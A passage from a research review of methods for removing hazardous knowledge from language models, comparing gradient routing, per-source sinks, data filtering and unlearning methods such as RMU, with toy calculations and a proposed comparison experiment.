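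Interference between examples explains this. Suppose a fact appears in only one article. Each time the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both learn part of the fact. Updates from other articles then gradually overwrite the backbone's part, but they overwrite the sinks much less because each sink is inactive for most articles. When the article next appears, its sinks already supply most of the answer, which leaves little error for the backbone to learn from. If many articles contain the fact, the backbone is trained on it again before other updates overwrite it, so the knowledge builds up there.

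A simplified calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows how much repetition could matter. The prediction is the sum of a backbone part and a sink part, and the correct answer is 1. Each appearance of the fact increases each part by a tenth of the remaining error. During one pass through the corpus, interference removes half of the backbone part but only 1 percent of the sink part. The table shows the backbone part once learning and forgetting balance, assuming the appearances are evenly spaced.

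| Articles that contain the fact | Share of the answer in the backbone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 200 | 73% |
| 200, all treated as one source | 1% |

If 200 articles contain a hazardous fact and each is its own source, deleting one article's sinks removes almost none of the fact. Deleting all 200 sets of sinks still leaves the backbone with 73 percent of the answer. Treating the articles as one source avoids this, because the shared sinks are trained on the fact as often as the backbone is and lose it more slowly. But the developer has to know before training which articles belong together.

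### Forgetting an article and forgetting a subject

Ghosal and colleagues tested NULLs with one billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for each article. They wrote fill-in-the-blank questions and scored each by the truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong answers, adjusted for length. They counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1.

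The model was compared with one retrained without the target article. Shared facts appeared in several articles, while unique and inferred facts appeared only in the target article. The retrained model got the unique facts wrong but got the inferred facts right, presumably by using related knowledge.

Switching off the article's sinks reduced the truth ratio on unique facts to about the level of the retrained model and left the ratio on shared and inferred facts almost unchanged. Two unlearning methods that train against the target article damaged shared facts about as quickly as facts specific to the article. NULLs averaged 0.560 on four general language tests and an ordinary model averaged 0.555, so the separation did not measurably lower scores on those tests.

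Keeping shared and inferred facts is the wrong result when the goal is to remove a dangerous capability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's data, and "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or body of knowledge when the developer has only some of the examples that teach it. The Wikipedia experiment succeeded at untraining. A developer removing a method for growing a pathogen needs unlearning, because it doesn't matter which document the model learned it from.

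NULLs come closer to that goal when the sources are larger. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text by meaning into 5,000 clusters, treating each cluster as a source and the books as one more. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one trained only on the web text in its loss on the books and in its answers to 200 questions about them. An automated search for prompts that would make the model recite the books did no better on it than on the comparison model.

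The removal also resisted relearning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model and the comparison model on part of the books, loss on the rest fell at about the same rate in each. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with a standard method recovered within ten steps. But the comparison model had trained on web text that probably discusses Harry Potter, so a model that matches it could still know something about the books.

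Both experiments switched off a source by activating the sinks of the most similar source instead. The original weights were still in the model, so anyone who downloaded it could switch the right sinks back on. A developer could permanently zero a source's sinks, but other sources use the same neurons. In the Wikipedia model, zeroing one article's sinks would delete 1.25 percent of the pool, and because the subsets are random, zeroing those of 55 articles would delete about half of it. A hazard spread over thousands of documents therefore needs its own source, which requires either hazard labels or a clustering that happens to group those documents together. Ghosal and colleagues describe removal requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

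### Routing before unlearning

Separation might also help a developer who removes a capability by further training instead of by deleting part of the model. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by training six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia data. They used selective gradient masking (SGTM) for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps and didn't delete the designated part afterwards. More routing led to less entanglement on three measures of how far apart the models' representations of biology articles and other articles were. The largest change was between 40 and 60 percent, which suggests that a developer might not have to route from the beginning.

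They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the routing. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict forget data worse, with the most weight on its confident predictions. Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains on retain data while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table shows how much retain loss had increased by the time each method had raised biology loss by 0.4.

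| Unlearning method | Reduction in retain cost, least entangled models compared with the most entangled |
|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times |

The WDR result is weak because the error ranges overlap. The trend with RMU had one exception, the model with 20 percent routing, which did about as well as those with much more. RMU also caused very little damage to begin with, so a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, routing reduced the damage from WGA by a similar factor, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

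The data and unlearning methods stayed the same, so they cannot explain the differences. But Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. For example, it may have changed how much biology the models knew before unlearning. The models were trained with SGTM's default settings, which had left an earlier Wikipedia model weak at biology even before ablation. If the heavily routed models also knew less biology, unlearning had less to remove, and the same rise in loss may not reflect the same amount of forgetting.

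If entanglement is the cause, and decorrelation reduces it in a language model, then decorrelation should also make unlearning less damaging. The experiment doesn't show whether decorrelation reduces entanglement. It also doesn't show whether less entangled models stay unlearned for longer, because Wybitul and colleagues didn't run a relearning test.

Cloud and colleagues provide a little evidence on durability. They combined Expand, Route, Ablate with RMU in their 28-million-parameter story model. After retraining on 64 forget stories, the combination kept forget loss higher than either method did alone. They tested it only with every forget story labelled, so it is unclear whether the combination helps when labels are missing, which is when a developer has most reason to use routing.

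### Filtering the clear cases and routing the doubtful ones

Developers could filter out documents that the classifier confidently identifies as hazardous and use gradient routing for those it is unsure about. No version of the model would then learn from the filtered documents, so theft of the full model would do less harm. The version for vetted users would still learn from the doubtful documents. Shilov and colleagues suggest using SGTM as one of several layers of defence, but no published experiment appears to test this combination.

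The main risk is that filtering could weaken absorption, the tendency of missed hazardous documents to train the designated part, because the clearest examples are probably the best for training that part to absorb. Suppose that, of every 100 hazardous documents, the classifier confidently flags 80, is unsure about 15 and misses five. The table uses the earlier toy model, in which every hazardous document teaches the same thing, to show how much the general parameters learn. The amount of training is measured as before.

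| Amount of training | Filter all 95 flagged documents | Filter 80 and route 15 | Route all 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 39% | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | 5% |

In this model, routing the doubtful documents is much better than filtering them too, but routing everything is better still. A compromise would be to route some of the confident cases as well. If the developer filtered 60 of the 80 confident cases and routed the other 20, the general parameters would have 11 percent instead of 20 percent. But routing those 20 would also put some of the worst material back into the full model.

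The doubtful group is also likely to contain a lot of harmless biology. If harmless biology makes up most of the designated part's training data, that part may also absorb ordinary biology from unlabelled text, and ablation would remove that knowledge. The developer could route only documents with a fairly high hazard score and leave the most ambiguous ones unlabelled, so that they train the whole network.

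Routing does better in the toy model partly because the model assumes a perfect mask. In gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), labelled text updates the general parameters about half the time, so filtering out the clearest cases would remove some direct leakage. A developer who doesn't need a full model also has less reason to keep those documents. The best split between filtering and routing therefore depends on the routing method and on who will use the model.

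### Filling missing combinations before routing

Decorrelation could help routing most when the classifier misses some kinds of hazardous document. If every document labelled hazardous uses specialist vocabulary, the designated part of the model may learn the vocabulary better than the hazardous content. That part would then contribute little to predictions on hazardous documents written in plain language, and the general parameters would learn the rest, as in the earlier example of unusual documents.

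Before routing, a developer could add hazardous documents written in plain language and harmless documents that use specialist vocabulary. The plain-language documents would help the designated part of the model recognise hazardous content that contains no jargon. The harmless documents, confidently labelled as data to retain, would train the general parameters on the vocabulary, so ablation might do less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. These benefits are inferences from the modularity theory and the absorption experiments.

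The new documents could put the hazard in the contexts where the classifier misses it. In the earlier corpus, 90 hazardous documents used specialist vocabulary and ten didn't. Suppose the classifier catches 95 percent of the documents with specialist vocabulary but only 20 percent of those without it. It then misses 12.5 documents on average, and in the toy model of absorption, 11 percent of the answer stays in the general parameters.

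Now the developer writes 90 more hazardous documents in plain language. If every new document keeps its hazard label, the figure falls to 6 percent. If the developer discards those labels and relies on the classifier to label the whole corpus, the classifier misses another 72 documents and the figure rises to 31 percent. The new documents can therefore improve the removal or make it much worse, depending on whether their labels are kept. Large training pipelines often split, deduplicate and recombine text, so the developer would need to attach the label to every fragment and check it just before training.

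The calculation treats all hazardous documents as interchangeable, so it leaves out the benefit of teaching the designated part about plain language. It also leaves out the risk that the designated part learns the style of the synthetic documents instead of the hazard. A developer should therefore test the model on human-written examples that were not used to generate the synthetic data.

A safer version adds only harmless documents. This avoids creating dangerous text and might still protect specialist vocabulary during ablation. But it gives the designated part of the model no new examples of hazards described in plain language, so it does little about the hazards the classifier misses.

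### Unlearning what remains after ablation

A developer could also route first, ablate the designated part, and then apply an unlearning method to any hazardous knowledge that remains. Ablation should leave less to unlearn, and routing should make unlearning the rest less damaging. Cloud and colleagues ran an early test of this idea with RMU, and Jin and colleagues have since tried a version on much larger models.

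REX starts with a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text updates the new experts, general text updates the old ones, and both update the routers. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

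On Intern-S2, one of the three models, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology test from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, whereas deleting the same number of original experts at random barely changed it. Unlearning with RMU after the new experts were deleted lowered accuracy further, to 29.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. About 70 percent of the total drop therefore came from unlearning.

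The two steps still seem to work better together. Jin and colleagues report that the same RMU cleanup left more hazardous knowledge in both biology and cybersecurity when they applied it to the original models. However, the combination also lowered performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Intern-S2's score fell from 85.0 to 81.0 percent with REX and to 84.3 percent with separately tuned RMU. Biology and health questions accounted for more than half of the drop with REX.

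After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, hazardous biology accuracy was 55.0 percent with REX and 82.0 percent with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before this fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb updates related to the hazard. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The instruction data also excluded life sciences. The comparison shows that a developer can continue training before release without restoring most of the knowledge, but it gives little evidence about what happens when an outsider fine-tunes the released model on hazardous text.

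The unlearning step is probably the easiest to undo. Rathi and Radford found that filtering's advantage over RMU in resisting fine-tuning grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover medical knowledge as the model treated with RMU. If routing leaves a lot of knowledge for RMU to suppress, the combined model could pass an ordinary test and then relearn the knowledge quickly when fine-tuned. A developer should therefore run the relearning test before and after the unlearning step to see how much lasting removal each step contributes.

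### An experiment to compare them

None of these studies varies both the data and the training method, so they can't show whether decorrelation adds anything to routing. A direct test would apply ordinary training and gradient routing separately to each of two corpora, one natural and one decorrelated. It could use Wikipedia again, with biology as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and technical language as the feature correlated with it. In the natural corpus, most biology articles would be technical and most other articles plain. In the decorrelated corpus, the proportion of technical articles would be the same for every subject.

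A language model could rewrite articles to create the missing combinations. Both corpora should contain the same amount of biology, since adding more could change the result by itself. They should also contain the same amount of rewritten text, so the language model would rewrite articles in the natural corpus without changing how technical they are.

The experiment needs to include both random and systematic label errors. In the systematic settings, the labeller could miss 20, 50 or 100 percent of the plainly written biology. Each would have a matching random setting in which the labeller misses the same number of biology tokens, chosen without regard to style. Adding a setting with perfect labels makes seven. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results with systematic errors in reinforcement learning, but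 those results don't show how a model would absorb missed documents during pretraining.

The rewritten articles should go through the same labeller as everything else, because decorrelation could backfire at this step. A smaller follow-up could keep their correct labels and measure the difference.

Ordinary training doesn't use hazard labels, so one model per corpus can serve all seven settings. The researchers would need the labels only to search for the biology units, and they should delete as many parameters as they delete from the routed models. Because the modularity theory relies on a penalty on activity, the experiment should also include ordinary training with such a penalty. The table gives the number of training runs, including runs with data filtering for comparison.

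| Training method | Natural corpus | Decorrelated corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, with an activity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient routing | 7 | 7 |
| Data filtering | 7 | 7 |

Three repetitions of all 32 runs would make 96 runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training 96 models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens each would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. By the same estimate, training one model of the largest size that Roland and colleagues trained, with 5 billion parameters and 99 billion tokens, takes about 3 × 10²¹. The experiment would therefore use less than a fifth of the compute of that run, plus the compute needed to rewrite the articles.

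Every method should get the same training compute, and the researchers should separately report the compute used for rewriting. They should measure forget loss, with logit calibration, separately on technical and plain biology, because an average could hide a failure on the kind the labeller misses. They should also measure retain loss separately on general topics and neighbouring subjects, and compare the methods' forget loss at equal retain loss.

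The relearning test should involve fine-tuning each model on biology text in both styles, using several amounts from half a million tokens up to the amount needed for full recovery. The reference should be a model trained without biology articles and stopped early enough to match the tested model's general performance.

If decorrelation helps ordinary models only with an activity penalty, the theory may be right about which data separates knowledge, but developers would also have to change their training. If it helps ordinary models and makes no difference to routed ones, routing already provides the separation and rewriting the corpus is wasted effort. If it helps routed models only when the labeller makes systematic errors, that would mean the new combinations help compensate for what the labeller misses. If it hurts routed models in those settings, that would suggest the rewritten articles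 added biology that the labeller missed, which the follow-up with correct labels could confirm.
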